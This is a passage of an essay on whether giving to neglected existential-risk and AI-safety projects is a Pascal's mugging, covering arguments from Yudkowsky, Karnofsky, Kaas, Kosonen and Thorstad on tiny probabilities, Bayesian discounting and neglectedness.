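*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) makes the same point with a story. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) In the story, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You are almost certain he is lying. He protests that this can't be a mugging, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent. You would still keep your wallet, because what matters is the chance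 that handing it over changes the result.

Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to escape the objection, because the outcome is still open and his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, since someone that close to a president may never influence anything the president does. Thornley also compares the chance only with the stranger's "1 in a bajillion", and almost any plan has a better chance than that. But even if he is too optimistic about his readers, he could still be right about which probability they should consider.

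### The whole route and the extra dollar

Thornley's test seems to count against all small gifts, since no gift of $100 has much chance of preventing an extinction. Yudkowsky had addressed this in 2013, when a reader asked him whether an argument for giving $100 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was a bad one. The argument was that the institute reduces existential risk by a probability that isn't tiny, and that although $100 adds only a tiny amount to that probability, the good at stake still justifies the gift.

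The reader gave the $100 after Yudkowsky replied that any large effort that either succeeds or fails will have a small chance of success per added dollar, and that this isn't Pascal's wager. He said it would be Pascal's wager only if humanity's whole route to safety were improbable and someone then used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of where the next dollar should go.

Yudkowsky also gave rough figures for what he counted as improbable. He was usually happy to drop a one-time probability of 0.1 per cent from his calculations. He thought 10 per cent was much too high to drop from a major strategic decision, but he would have been uncomfortable building his life around it. If an asteroid had a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, and nobody was working on it though it might be possible to stop, he would have kept working on AI while "screaming pretty loudly about the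 asteroid on the side". The 10 per cent in that example is the chance of the catastrophe, and he didn't say how likely it was that the asteroid could be stopped.

His reasons were largely practical. Someone who panics at every 0.01 per cent chance of something enormous will find dozens of them and have no time for anything likelier. He also expected better odds to be available somewhere, so nobody needed to pursue such small ones. Anyone who planned a life around a 1-in-10,000 chance of a huge benefit was, he wrote, "almost certainly doomed in practice". A reader jokingly agreed that such a person would be doomed 9,999 times out of 10,000. This is also an objection, because the remaining case can outweigh all the others in an expected value calculation.

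Yudkowsky's test rules out the project in the worked example, but it would favour a $100 billion programme with a 1-in-10 chance of preventing extinction. A $100 gift would pay for a billionth of that programme, so it would have a one in ten billion chance of preventing extinction, the same as in the worked example.

Premise 5 can't justify that difference, because the two gifts have the same expected value. A better justification is that people have some practice in judging 1-in-10 chances and very little in judging one-in-a-million chances of things that have never happened. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people judge chances as low as 1 in 10,000 tolerably well but mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. On this view, a low figure for the whole route may be worthless, but a low figure for one gift doesn't raise the same doubt if it comes only from dividing a believable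 figure by the number of gifts.

### Votes, insurance and safety rules

Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, asks whether anyone who refuses Pascal's mugger must also refuse a charity that wants $5 to help prevent human extinction. The one clear difference he sees is that the mugger gives no reason to think that paying him is the most likely way to save a fantastic number of people. A child saved from malaria might grow up to discover and rescue those people, which is hardly less plausible than the mugger's story. But a group that works directly on preventing extinction is more likely to prevent it than a randomly chosen child is.

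Kokotajlo also argues that such work "shelters in the herd" of ordinary behaviour, because people routinely act on chances just as low. He cites two models of the chance that one more researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would avert a catastrophe, with estimates ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. By comparison, he puts the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election at about 1 in 10 million.

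Few people think it foolish to vote with a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding the election. Suppose the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans. That chance is then worth $3,300 to the country, which is well worth an hour in line. A decisive vote is less likely in a larger electorate, but it benefits more people.

*If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (Wiblin, 2012) compares volunteering on a presidential campaign with devoting a career to averting a global catastrophe. Wiblin puts a volunteer's chance of swinging the election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He guesses that a talented person's chance of averting a catastrophe would be only ten or a hundred times lower, with far more at stake. He has never heard anyone dismiss campaigning merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though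 people may doubt it is worth the effort for other reasons. He sees no point between the two cases at which we should stop trusting expected value.

Safety rules deal with similar odds. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise handling engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that people don't consider it fanatical for a cyclist to wear a helmet.

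Asteroid detection resembles the worked example more closely, because it too is meant to prevent extinction. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over the next century, and most people are glad that astronomers keep watch. If they have an even chance of detecting and stopping whatever comes, their chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 2 million, half the figure for the worked example. The asteroid figure is low because a catastrophic impact is unlikely, whereas the figure in the worked example is low because the remedy probably won't work, even though the danger is fairly likely.

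The same difference makes insurance a poor comparison. Suppose a $300,000 house has a 1-in-3,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $100, but it is reasonable for the owner to pay $150 for a policy because losing the house would ruin her. She can base her decision on the chance of a fire because the insurer will almost certainly pay if there is one. The project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an extinction that is 5 per cent likely, so it would work in only 1 in 50,000 of the cases where humanity needs it. If the fire policy paid out that rarely after a fire, she would not pay anything close to $150 for it.

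Most of these cases support a career or a whole project better than they support a small gift. Kokotajlo reports an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that doubling AI safety's funding, then about $10 million a year, would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing a serious catastrophe. Even if a single extra $10 million were enough to provide that chance, a $100 gift would provide only a one-in-a-billion chance.

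Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge the same problem. They suggest that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which seems high enough for a society to act on. A $10,000 share of that spending has a one-in-ten-billion chance. (They write $10 billion in this calculation, which would give one in a hundred billion.) They doubt that any commonplace decision relies on odds like that. Wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, but they concede that this may not be why people wear one.

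### Where the comparison breaks down

We know roughly how likely a vote is to be decisive because polls show how close the race is, officials count the votes, and small elections sometimes end in ties. Astronomers can likewise estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from craters and from the objects they have tracked. With such evidence, an estimate of one in a trillion could be as trustworthy as an estimate of one in ten. A new project has no comparable record, so the worked example's 1 in 1,000 had to be a guess.

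Elections and flights also happen many times. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so a precaution that prevents one crash in a million flights will probably save a planeload of people before long, and the accident statistics will show it. The first commenter on Wiblin's post objected that expected value makes sense only over many repetitions, and that Pascal would need to meet about a quadrillion muggers before paying them became a good policy. The commenter added that careers provide this repetition when many people each devote one life to a cause.

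That works only if their efforts can succeed or fail separately. Ten thousand people who wear seat belts run ten thousand separate risks, so a small benefit to each becomes a fairly predictable benefit to the group. Ten thousand donors who give $100 each to the project in the worked example are all making the same bet, and if the project fails, none of them achieves anything. To come closer to the seat-belt case, they would have to fund many unrelated projects. A thousand projects, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance, would produce one success on average and at least one about 63 per cent of the time.

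Repetition can't be essential, though. If an asteroid had a 10 per cent chance of hitting Earth next year, it would be absurd to do nothing on the grounds that this had never happened and could happen only once. Repetition does make an estimate easier to check and the result more predictable, which matters most when the estimate is a guess and the chance is very low.

### One gift or part of a larger effort

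Anyone who wants to ignore negligible chances has to say what counts as a single act. Wiblin notes that a fixed cut-off could imply that one person should avoid a project but a hundred people should go ahead with it together, because the group's chance is about a hundred times higher.

In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen lists some proposed cut-offs. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the right level varies from person to person. The table applies these figures to the worked example.

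| What counts as the act | Chance of preventing extinction | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $100 gift | 1 in 10 billion | ignore | ignore | count |
| The $1 million project | 1 in 1 million | ignore | ignore | count |
| A thousand such projects, costing $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | count | count | count |

The donor writes the same cheque in every row. How the donation is described matters only to people who use a cut-off. It makes no difference to someone who goes by expected value, because the cost rises in proportion to the chance, and each expected life costs about $120 in all three rows.

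Cut-offs also go wrong when we divide a risk or benefit too finely. On one rough estimate, a person in Britain who crosses a road without looking has a chance of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Buffon would ignore that. But someone who crosses without looking once a day for seventy years has nearly a 1-in-5 chance of being hurt. Likewise, if we spread Ord's one-in-six existential risk evenly over every hour of the century, each hour's share is about 1 in 5 million. Kosonen says it would be mad to ignore a high total risk because each hour's share is low. A cut-off would even weaken the case for donating mosquito nets, because a gift that will probably save some child has only a minute chance of saving any particular child.

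Kosonen's main example concerns the donation's chance. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems could each fire at it for a small cost, with a tiny chance of hitting it. Suppose there are ten million systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If they all fire, at least one will almost certainly hit the asteroid and save Earth. But if every operator ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, none of them will fire and the asteroid will kill everyone. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* makes the same point more briefly: each person's low chance of preventing an AI catastrophe can't mean that nobody should try.

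Kosonen concludes that a cut-off for negligible chances gives absurd advice unless it takes other people's choices into account. If it does, she argues, it no longer counts against reducing existential risk, because the people working on that have a more than negligible chance of success as a group. One objection is that a donor controls only her own money. Similarly, if the other operators have already decided whether to fire, one operator's shot adds one in a million to the chance of success whatever they do, and it is unclear why someone who cares only about results should credit herself with the group's chance.

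Under premise 3, no one else is working on the neglected project, which raises a further difficulty. The operators in the asteroid case have ten million colleagues, whereas this donor has at most the other people who might fund the same $1 million project. A fair bundle includes only the work that her gift helps to complete, which here means the project itself. If the bundle included the whole worldwide effort against extinction, even the most hopeless project would be credited with good prospects that might come entirely from other projects.

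## How to estimate a chance that nobody knows

The worked example gives its project a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, but nobody measured that figure. Karnofsky argued in 2011 that low guesses at unknown chances are usually far less cautious than they look. A donor might defend the 1-in-1,000 figure as cautious because it is low. Even if she cut it to 1 in 10,000, the project would still do four times as much expected good as mosquito nets. Premise 2 seems to allow such guesses, because it requires only that nobody know the chance to be negligible.

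### A formula for discounting rough estimates

If one restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75, most people would expect a better meal at the second. Karnofsky used this example in GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* to show what goes wrong when donors rank charities by estimated value and ignore how reliable each estimate is. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, dealt with this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 and averaging them with the real ones. The same rule would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

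The imaginary reviews act as a prior, or what someone believes before looking at the evidence. A Bayesian adjustment moves a rough estimate towards the prior, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable.

For good deeds, Karnofsky imagined that experience has taught you to expect a bell curve (a normal distribution). The value of your actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. Someone then claims that a particular action is worth X. The claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so its error has a standard deviation of X. The adjustment works like this:

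1. Weight each figure by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the claim gets 1/X².
2. Take the weighted average: (1 × 0 + 1/X² × X) / (1 + 1/X²).
3. Multiply top and bottom by X². The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1).

The last column of the table shows a cruder method, which assumes a 99.99 per cent chance that the claim is worthless and a 0.01 per cent chance that it is correct.

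| Claimed value (X) | Bayesian adjustment | Cruder method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

The cruder method cuts every claim by the same large factor, so anyone can overcome it by claiming more. Under Karnofsky's formula, a larger claim counts for less when X is above 1, so a Pascal's mugger who threatens a hundred people should worry you less than one who threatens a single person.

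This happens only because the error grows with the claim. If a claim of 10 had an error of 1 instead of 10, its adjusted value would be 5, about fifty times higher. The formula reduces large claims that have little evidence behind them but barely changes those with good evidence.

Karnofsky trusted the intuitions behind the formula more than the formula. He pointed out that if we take unreliable estimates at face value, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should let the child drown whenever he makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two people. Charities would also have no reason to reveal how they spend their money, since donors would reward the highest estimate however weak the evidence for it.

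Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't usefully say what the prior for charities should be. BeerAdvocate could calculate an average score from its own data, but its choice of ten imaginary reviews was a judgement call. He recalled that when the site switched to a weaker prior, lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones at the top of its list. The choice of prior is bound to matter a great deal for projects that nobody has tried, too.

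### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A donor who compares many projects has another reason to distrust the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who take estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. In their example, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* repeats, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85. With a hundred such options, it would average about 2.5.

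Someone who picks the most promising of a hundred neglected projects therefore tends to pick the one she has most overrated. This curse weakens as the projects' true values move further apart, a finding that Smith and Winkler kept when they corrected some faulty figures a year later.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is also a Bayesian adjustment. A paper on decision trees presented a similar method a year later, as its co-author recalls in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The difficulty is finding a prior. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a former GiveWell analyst argues that the remedy suits organisations with plenty of past estimates and carefully measured results to compare them with. New causes have neither. He imagines guessing the chance that someone will build a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime. He starts with 1 in 10,000,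 then thinks it may be 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise, which is based more on mood than on measurement.

Compromises like that are also misleading for a mathematical reason, which Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, explains in an imaginary dialogue between Pascal and a friend. Suppose you are equally likely to judge a chance correctly, ten times too high or ten times too low. Your guesses will then be too high on average. If the true chance is 1 in a million, they will average 3.7 in a million, because the high ones add more than the low ones subtract. For the same reason, a donor who is torn evenly between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 has an average of about 1 in 200, five times her compromise of 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that average comes from the more optimistic guess, so she most needs to check that one.

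Allowing for mistakes can also raise an estimate. Russell's Pascal knows that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but he can't tell them apart. If a mugger strikes him as the more honest kind, he should halve his estimate of 10⁻¹⁶, and if a mugger strikes him as the less honest kind, he should multiply his estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by 5,000. Pascal finds it bizarre that he should be more willing to accept an offer from a mugger who looks especially shifty. But the logic is sound, so a donor who gives a project one chance in a trillion on a hunch may well be guessing too low.

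### The 2013 reply

Steven Kaas wrote a long reply to Karnofsky in 2013, and Yudkowsky's statement of the whole argument appeared beneath it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid for and supervised Kaas's work, so the reply was hardly neutral. Kaas accepted that high returns are rare and that shaky estimates need discounting. But he denied that the discount could be large enough to make work on existential risk a poor use of money, unless one had practically ruled out high returns in advance.

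Karnofsky's bell curve has thin tails, meaning that extreme values are almost impossible. A value ten standard deviations above the mean is 10²² times less likely than one at the mean. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that vaccinations in poor countries seem to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. If charities followed a bell curve, fewer than 1 in 10,000 would be even four standard deviations above the mean, so outliers like these should hardly exist.

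Shulman objected that the thin-tailed prior, a bell curve, would let someone conclude that humanity is doomed just by studying the average charity, which is absurd. He called this a charity doomsday argument. If humanity has a decent chance of a long future, then some past projects, such as tracking asteroids, did an immense amount of good per dollar. The prior implies that no charity does that much good, so it also implies that humanity has no decent chance of a long future.

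Kaas also tried a prior with thicker tails, in which 1 charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and 1 in a million saves at least 100,000. Multiplying each chance by the number of lives gives 1 for the lower claim and 0.1 for the higher, so evidence ten times as strong for the higher claim would roughly make up the difference. He added that many of the million charities are obviously not trying to achieve anything so large, which makes the exceptional one easier to pick out.

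Kaas worked out how sceptical a donor has to be by treating an estimate as either correct or worthless. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute had estimated in a talk that research on AI risk saves eight living people per dollar. Kaas compared this with aid that saves a life for about $1,000. To prefer the aid, a donor would have to give Salamon's estimate less than about a 1-in-10,000 chance of being right, and a far lower chance if future generations count.

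Kaas's charge of extreme confidence applies only to sceptics who accept an enormous payoff and still reject the project by adjusting its value. In the worked example, the project's estimated value is only 41 times that of nets, so a donor who thinks the estimate has a 1-in-50 chance of being right should buy nets, and there is nothing extreme about that. If she used Bostrom's low figure of 10¹⁶ future lives instead, the estimate would be 50 million times the value of nets, and to reject the project on these grounds she would have to give the estimate less than a 1-in-50-million chance of being right.

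Kaas also warned that a donor can count the same doubt twice. If a project's backers have already lowered their estimate of its chance of success from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 because such projects usually fail, the donor shouldn't lower it again for the same reason.

### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied in the comments that his prior concerned how much better one action could be than another, and that he hadn't assigned an extremely low probability to any particular event. Suppose action A has a one in ten billion chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and action B has a 50% chance of saving one. Someone who concludes that A is vastly better may have misjudged A's chance or overlooked B's later effects. A child saved from malaria may help other people, who help others in turn, and this could have a slight chance of affecting everyone.

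Kaas had estimated one such indirect effect. He supposed that the 100 million people of a poor country would together bring forward the settlement of space by a month, so saving one of them would bring it forward by about 25 milliseconds. On Bostrom's view that a short delay matters little compared with extinction, $1 million of aid would be worth about as much as lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a million billion. The claimed reduction in the worked example is one part in a million. Kaas acknowledged that economic growth might also make extinction more or less likely, which could matter much more than how soon space is settled.

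Karnofsky also argued that you can start with a tiny prior and still be open to changing your mind. If someone is about to pick a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, you must give each number a minute chance, yet you will probably believe them immediately when they announce the result. This is a fair reply to the objection that a minute probability is always a mistake. But the announcement is strong evidence because the person would hardly ever have named that number if a different one had come up. A mugger would name a huge number of victims whether or not he could harm them. Fundraisers fall somewhere in between, since most are sincere but all need money.

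By the end, the two sides were closer than Kaas's essay suggested. Karnofsky agreed that Bayesian adjustment doesn't defeat the case for every existential risk charity, but he thought it did for a charity that relied on the size of the stakes and gave no strong argument that it could make a difference. Kaas had also denied that donors must support the first charity to name a large enough number. They still disagreed about how strong a case a charity has to make, and probably about whether the institute had made one.

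In a 2011 comment on GiveWell's post, Yudkowsky said that anyone who couldn't argue for "a medium probability of a large impact" shouldn't bother. He also asked which people Karnofsky thought were falling for Pascal's mugging. A reader replied by citing the estimate of eight lives per dollar, which the reader thought any reasonable person would consider Pascal's mugging.

### The remote possibility of ten per cent

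Yudkowsky also worried about the opposite error, and illustrated it with a story from 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard thought that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, which would make an atomic bomb possible. Enrico Fermi said "Nuts!", and Szilard went with a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to ask why. Fermi explained that there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium atoms would release neutrons, which might then split more atoms. Asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a ten per cent chance of dying of pneumonia.

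Yudkowsky thought Fermi should never have said anything as low as ten per cent, so he rejected the reading of this exchange as a lesson in multiplying a low probability by a large stake. In his view, existing physics pointed towards a chain reaction, and only some unknown fact could have ruled one out. He suspected that Fermi was playing the doubting senior scientist, and would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. If people lower their estimates whenever a high one would oblige them to act, multiplying by the stakes won't correct for this, because they can always choose a lower number.

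He advised people to take the evidence at face value and not to adjust their estimates only downwards. He would reject any rule of reasoning that led people to ignore a real catastrophe. He gave the example of people who lower their estimates because most people who think they can save the world are cranks. If everyone did that, nobody would respond when the world did need saving.

Readers challenged Yudkowsky's history. One quoted Fermi's partner, Herbert Anderson, who wrote that nothing known at the time guaranteed that fission would release neutrons, and that somebody had to observe it in an experiment. On that account, Fermi's guess of ten per cent was defensible, and running the experiment was the right response. Another reader said the pessimists had been right about fusion power, which people have expected within about thirty years since the middle of the twentieth century. A single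 famous underestimate doesn't show which way scientists usually err. Yudkowsky's test also has a drawback, because a rule that never ignores a real catastrophe will raise many false alarms, and a donor can't pay to answer them all.

### Listing steps and listing routes

Listing everything that has to go right can make an estimate too low without the estimator noticing. If a project needs ten things to happen and each has a 50 per cent chance, it has a 1-in-1,024 chance of success. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the project has about a 1-in-9 chance, so modest errors at every step can change the result a hundredfold. People also tend to forget that the chance given to each step has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. A team that has already solved nine hard problems is more likely to solve the tenth than a team that has solved none.

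A list of steps usually describes only one way of succeeding. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. The reader gave the four necessary conditions chances of at least 95, 80, 30 and 20 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. Yudkowsky objected that the list left out ways around a failed condition. For instance, if the company storing the bodies went bankrupt, another might take them over, as had already happened once.

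Suppose the 20 per cent was the chance that the company survives, and that if it fails there is a 1-in-4 chance of a takeover. The chance of getting past that step is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40 per cent. This doubles the overall estimate to 9 per cent, just as doubling any figure on the original list would.

Optimists can abuse the method just as easily, by listing more routes to success and treating them as independent. Ten independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each give a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one works. But if all ten depend on the same unproven theory, they will mostly fail together, and the true figure may be barely above 1 per cent. Someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing which list to lengthen, so a donor should look at both lists before she accepts the total.

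### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more principled reason for a low prior, in response to Pascal's mugging. If one person's choice decides what happens to N people, then only about one person in N can be in that position. So before you look at any evidence, your chance of being that person should be roughly 1/N. Multiplying that chance by N lives gives about one life, however many victims the mugger names. Yudkowsky called the 1/N factor a leverage penalty.

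The penalty solves the mugging but has an awkward consequence, which Yudkowsky explored in *Pascal's Muggle* in 2013. A shabby stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) for five dollars, and you put the chance that he can do so at one in a googolplex. He then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. You should surely start to wonder about him, but under the penalty you can't. If there is even a 1-in-10²⁰ chance that you would hallucinate such a sight, seeing it can raise the odds in his favour by a factor of at most 10²⁰. That makes no real difference to one in a googolplex, and no other experience a human being could have would raise the odds enough either.

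For projects that protect people now alive, the penalty is about 1 in 8 billion, and ordinary evidence can overcome that. Kaas gave the example of running into an acquaintance in a foreign country. The odds against the person in front of you being that acquaintance may be billions to one, but you recognise their face and are soon nearly certain.

Bostrom's high figure of 10⁵² future lives is a harder case. Kaas imagined a magic coin that always lands heads if an immense future is at stake and we can prevent its loss, and is otherwise fair. He expected most people to change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row, but under the leverage penalty they should wait for about 173. He also thought that our apparent position, early in a history that could last billions of years, is strong evidence that we have unusual leverage. Explaining that evidence away would require an odd hypothesis, such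 as that we live in a simulation or that settling other stars is impossible.

### A "nontrivial" chance

In December 2025, Thorstad complained that longtermists habitually answered objections with a made-up probability, a move he called the nontrivial probability gambit. A critic argues that some claim about the distant future is implausible and lacks good evidence. The longtermist offers no new evidence, but replies that the claim surely deserves at least a 1 per cent chance, and that 1 per cent of an astronomical value is still astronomical.

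Thorstad thought this argument proved too much, because anyone can invent a claim with enormous stakes. For example, someone could claim that everyone in the future will spend their lives tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and Thorstad would give that a chance below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless such claims and most of them contradict one another, so nearly all must have tiny probabilities. He concluded that a strong claim about the future starts with a tiny probability, which only argument can raise.

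The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that produce the highest values combine several strong claims: existential risk is between 10 and 20 per cent this century, will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and will then stay low for a million years or longer. Thorstad didn't find it obvious that the combination deserves a chance of 1 in 100, or even of 1 in 10¹⁵. He also noted that relying on several unlikely assumptions makes the combined chance much smaller. If six independent assumptions each have a 1 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is one in a trillion.

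Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad had quoted, replied that he had never meant to argue for 1 per cent. His point was only that a hypothesis can be "probably false", as Thorstad's earlier paper called this one, and still dominate the calculation unless its chance is negligible. He also denied that Thorstad could treat his own priors as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone who disagreed. People start with different views about what is plausible, and whoever wants to change someone's mind has to give them a reason.

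Other readers thought the carols were a poor comparison. One pointed out that hardly anybody wants a future of compulsory carols, whereas most people want humanity to survive and will go on working for it. That is a reason to think lasting safety is more likely than an arbitrary story, but it doesn't show how likely lasting safety is.

In a related exchange about whether optimists are just as overconfident as their critics, one commenter argued that giving humanity a real chance of a vast future means being almost certain that it won't die out in any given distant century, but withdrew the objection after working through the numbers. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 in 2 in the second century, 1 in 3 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving N centuries is then 1/N, and the expected number of centuries is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The expected future can therefore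 be enormous without near-certainty about the fiftieth century, though this assumes that the risk keeps falling forever.

Yetter-Chappell is right that "probably false" isn't enough to dismiss a large stake. But telling a donor who has no view about the hypothesis that 1 per cent would be enough doesn't give her a reason to choose 1 per cent over one in a trillion. Yetter-Chappell dismisses Pascal's mugger by giving his story a negligible chance, and Thorstad does the same with the compulsory carols, so both accept that some claims are too incredible for their stakes to matter, though they disagree about which ones.

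### What a new project can offer

The same question arises about the project's chance of success. In the comments on GiveWell's 2011 post, a reader asked Yudkowsky what people should do if they thought the Singularity Institute's chance of success was small. He told them to look for something with at least a medium chance. If they couldn't think of anything, they should find whoever seemed most competent among the people working on the problem, and "gamble on something interesting happening" if those people got more money. Donors can follow this second suggestion without estimating a probability, but they still need some evidence of competence.

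One practical reason to place the burden of proof on the project is that a donor has limited money, while there is no limit to the number of projects whose chance of success nobody knows to be negligible. If sceptics had to disprove each one, she would have no way to choose among those nobody had examined, and a vague proposal would have an advantage over a precise one because it is harder to refute. But she can't demand a record of success either, because nothing new could meet that standard. It would also fail Yudkowsky's test, since she would ignore real dangers that nobody had faced before.

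Between these extremes, Karnofsky looked for several unrelated reasons to believe a claim. In his formula, a single claim of 10 with an error of 10 has an adjusted value of 0.099. If ten independent analyses of equal quality all arrive at 10, the value rises to 0.91, and with a hundred it rises to 5. Kaas replied that the strength of the evidence matters, not the number of sources. One observation that is four times as likely if the project works is as good as two that are each twice as likely. He added that evidence for one step doesn't support the others, so even ten proofs that a vaccine can be made don't show that anybody will distribute it in time.

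Coverage Critic recommends asking experts who think about the problem in different ways, and favouring projects whose interim results donors can observe. For example, a team that wants to detect new pathogens could show that its method detects ordinary influenza in one city's sewage. Work on a technology that doesn't exist yet is harder to test, but outsiders can still check whether its first results are correct and whether anyone else finds them useful.

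A cheap test can change the decision. One donor gives the backers of the worked example only a 1-in-100 chance of being right, and thinks the project is hopeless if they are wrong. If she pays the whole $1 million at once, she saves 82 expected lives at about $12,200 each, so she should buy nets instead. But if the first $50,000 pays for a test that reveals whether the backers are right, and she pays the other $950,000 only if they pass, she still saves 82 expected lives and expects to spend only $59,500 (50,000 + 0.01 × 950,000), or about $730 a life. Even if the test wrongly passed one hopeless project in ten, each life would cost about $1,900, still well below the $5,000 benchmark for nets. Not knowing whether the chance is negligible is therefore a good enough reason for her to pay for the test, but not for the whole project.

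## What it means that no one else is working on it

Under Premise 3, no one else is working on the project, so without new effort its chance of success is about zero. A donor could take this as encouragement, because nobody has used up the easiest gains yet, or as a warning, because people who know more than she does may have considered the project and decided against it.

### Why money may go further in an empty field

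Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. A problem is important if solving it would do a lot of good, and tractable if extra work would solve much of it. The charity 80,000 Hours turned the three criteria into ratios, which *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* sets out:

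good per extra dollar = (good / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

Suppose that solving 1 per cent of a problem saves 10,000 lives, and that a 1 per cent increase in resources solves 0.1 per cent of it. That increase then saves 1,000 lives. If the world spends $10 million on the problem, the increase costs $100,000, or $100 a life. If the world spends $1 billion, the same increase costs $10 million, or $10,000 a life.

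The formula is always true, because the units cancel. But it favours neglected problems only if a 1 per cent increase solves about as much in a small field as in a large one. That happens when returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of total spending does the same amount of good:

1. If every doubling adds the same amount, the total good from x dollars is k ln x plus a constant, where k is larger for more important and more tractable problems.
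2. The value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve, which is k/x.
3. If one field has spent ten times as much as another with the same k, its next dollar does a tenth as much good.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explains why research might work like this. His example is a field with ten problems that cost $1,000 each to solve, ten that cost $10,000 and ten that cost $100,000, all equally worth solving. If researchers start with the cheapest, each batch does as much good as the one before but costs ten times as much. In his model, the pattern is similar even if they work on every problem at once. He cites new medicines as evidence. Spending on them in the US has grown exponentially, while the number of approvals has risen at a roughly steady pace, as we would expect if returns were logarithmic.

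His model leaves out fields in which one discovery matters far more than all the others, and work on existential risk may well be such a field. But he argues that the expected benefit of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty is often roughly logarithmic too. If you have no idea whether a solution will cost $1 million or $1 billion, each doubling of spending between those amounts has about the same chance of solving the problem.

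### When the total so far is zero

Under premise 3 nobody has spent anything, so x is 0 and k/x is undefined. As x approaches 0, k/x grows without limit, so the formula implies that the first few cents would do more good than any amount spent later. That would be true even of a perpetual motion machine, as long as k was above zero. In a comment beneath the post *A cause can be too neglected*, its author noted the same problem in the three ratios, since any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms.

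Cotton-Barratt expects his rule of logarithmic returns to fail at the start of a field. He mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number, and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in young ones. Counting contributors may be a poor way to measure progress, however. If total good is k√x, where x is spending, the next dollar does k/(2√x) of good. It would then do ten times as much good in a field with a hundredth of another's spending, compared with a hundred times as much under logarithmic returns. Under square-root returns, the first million dollars also does a finite amount of good.

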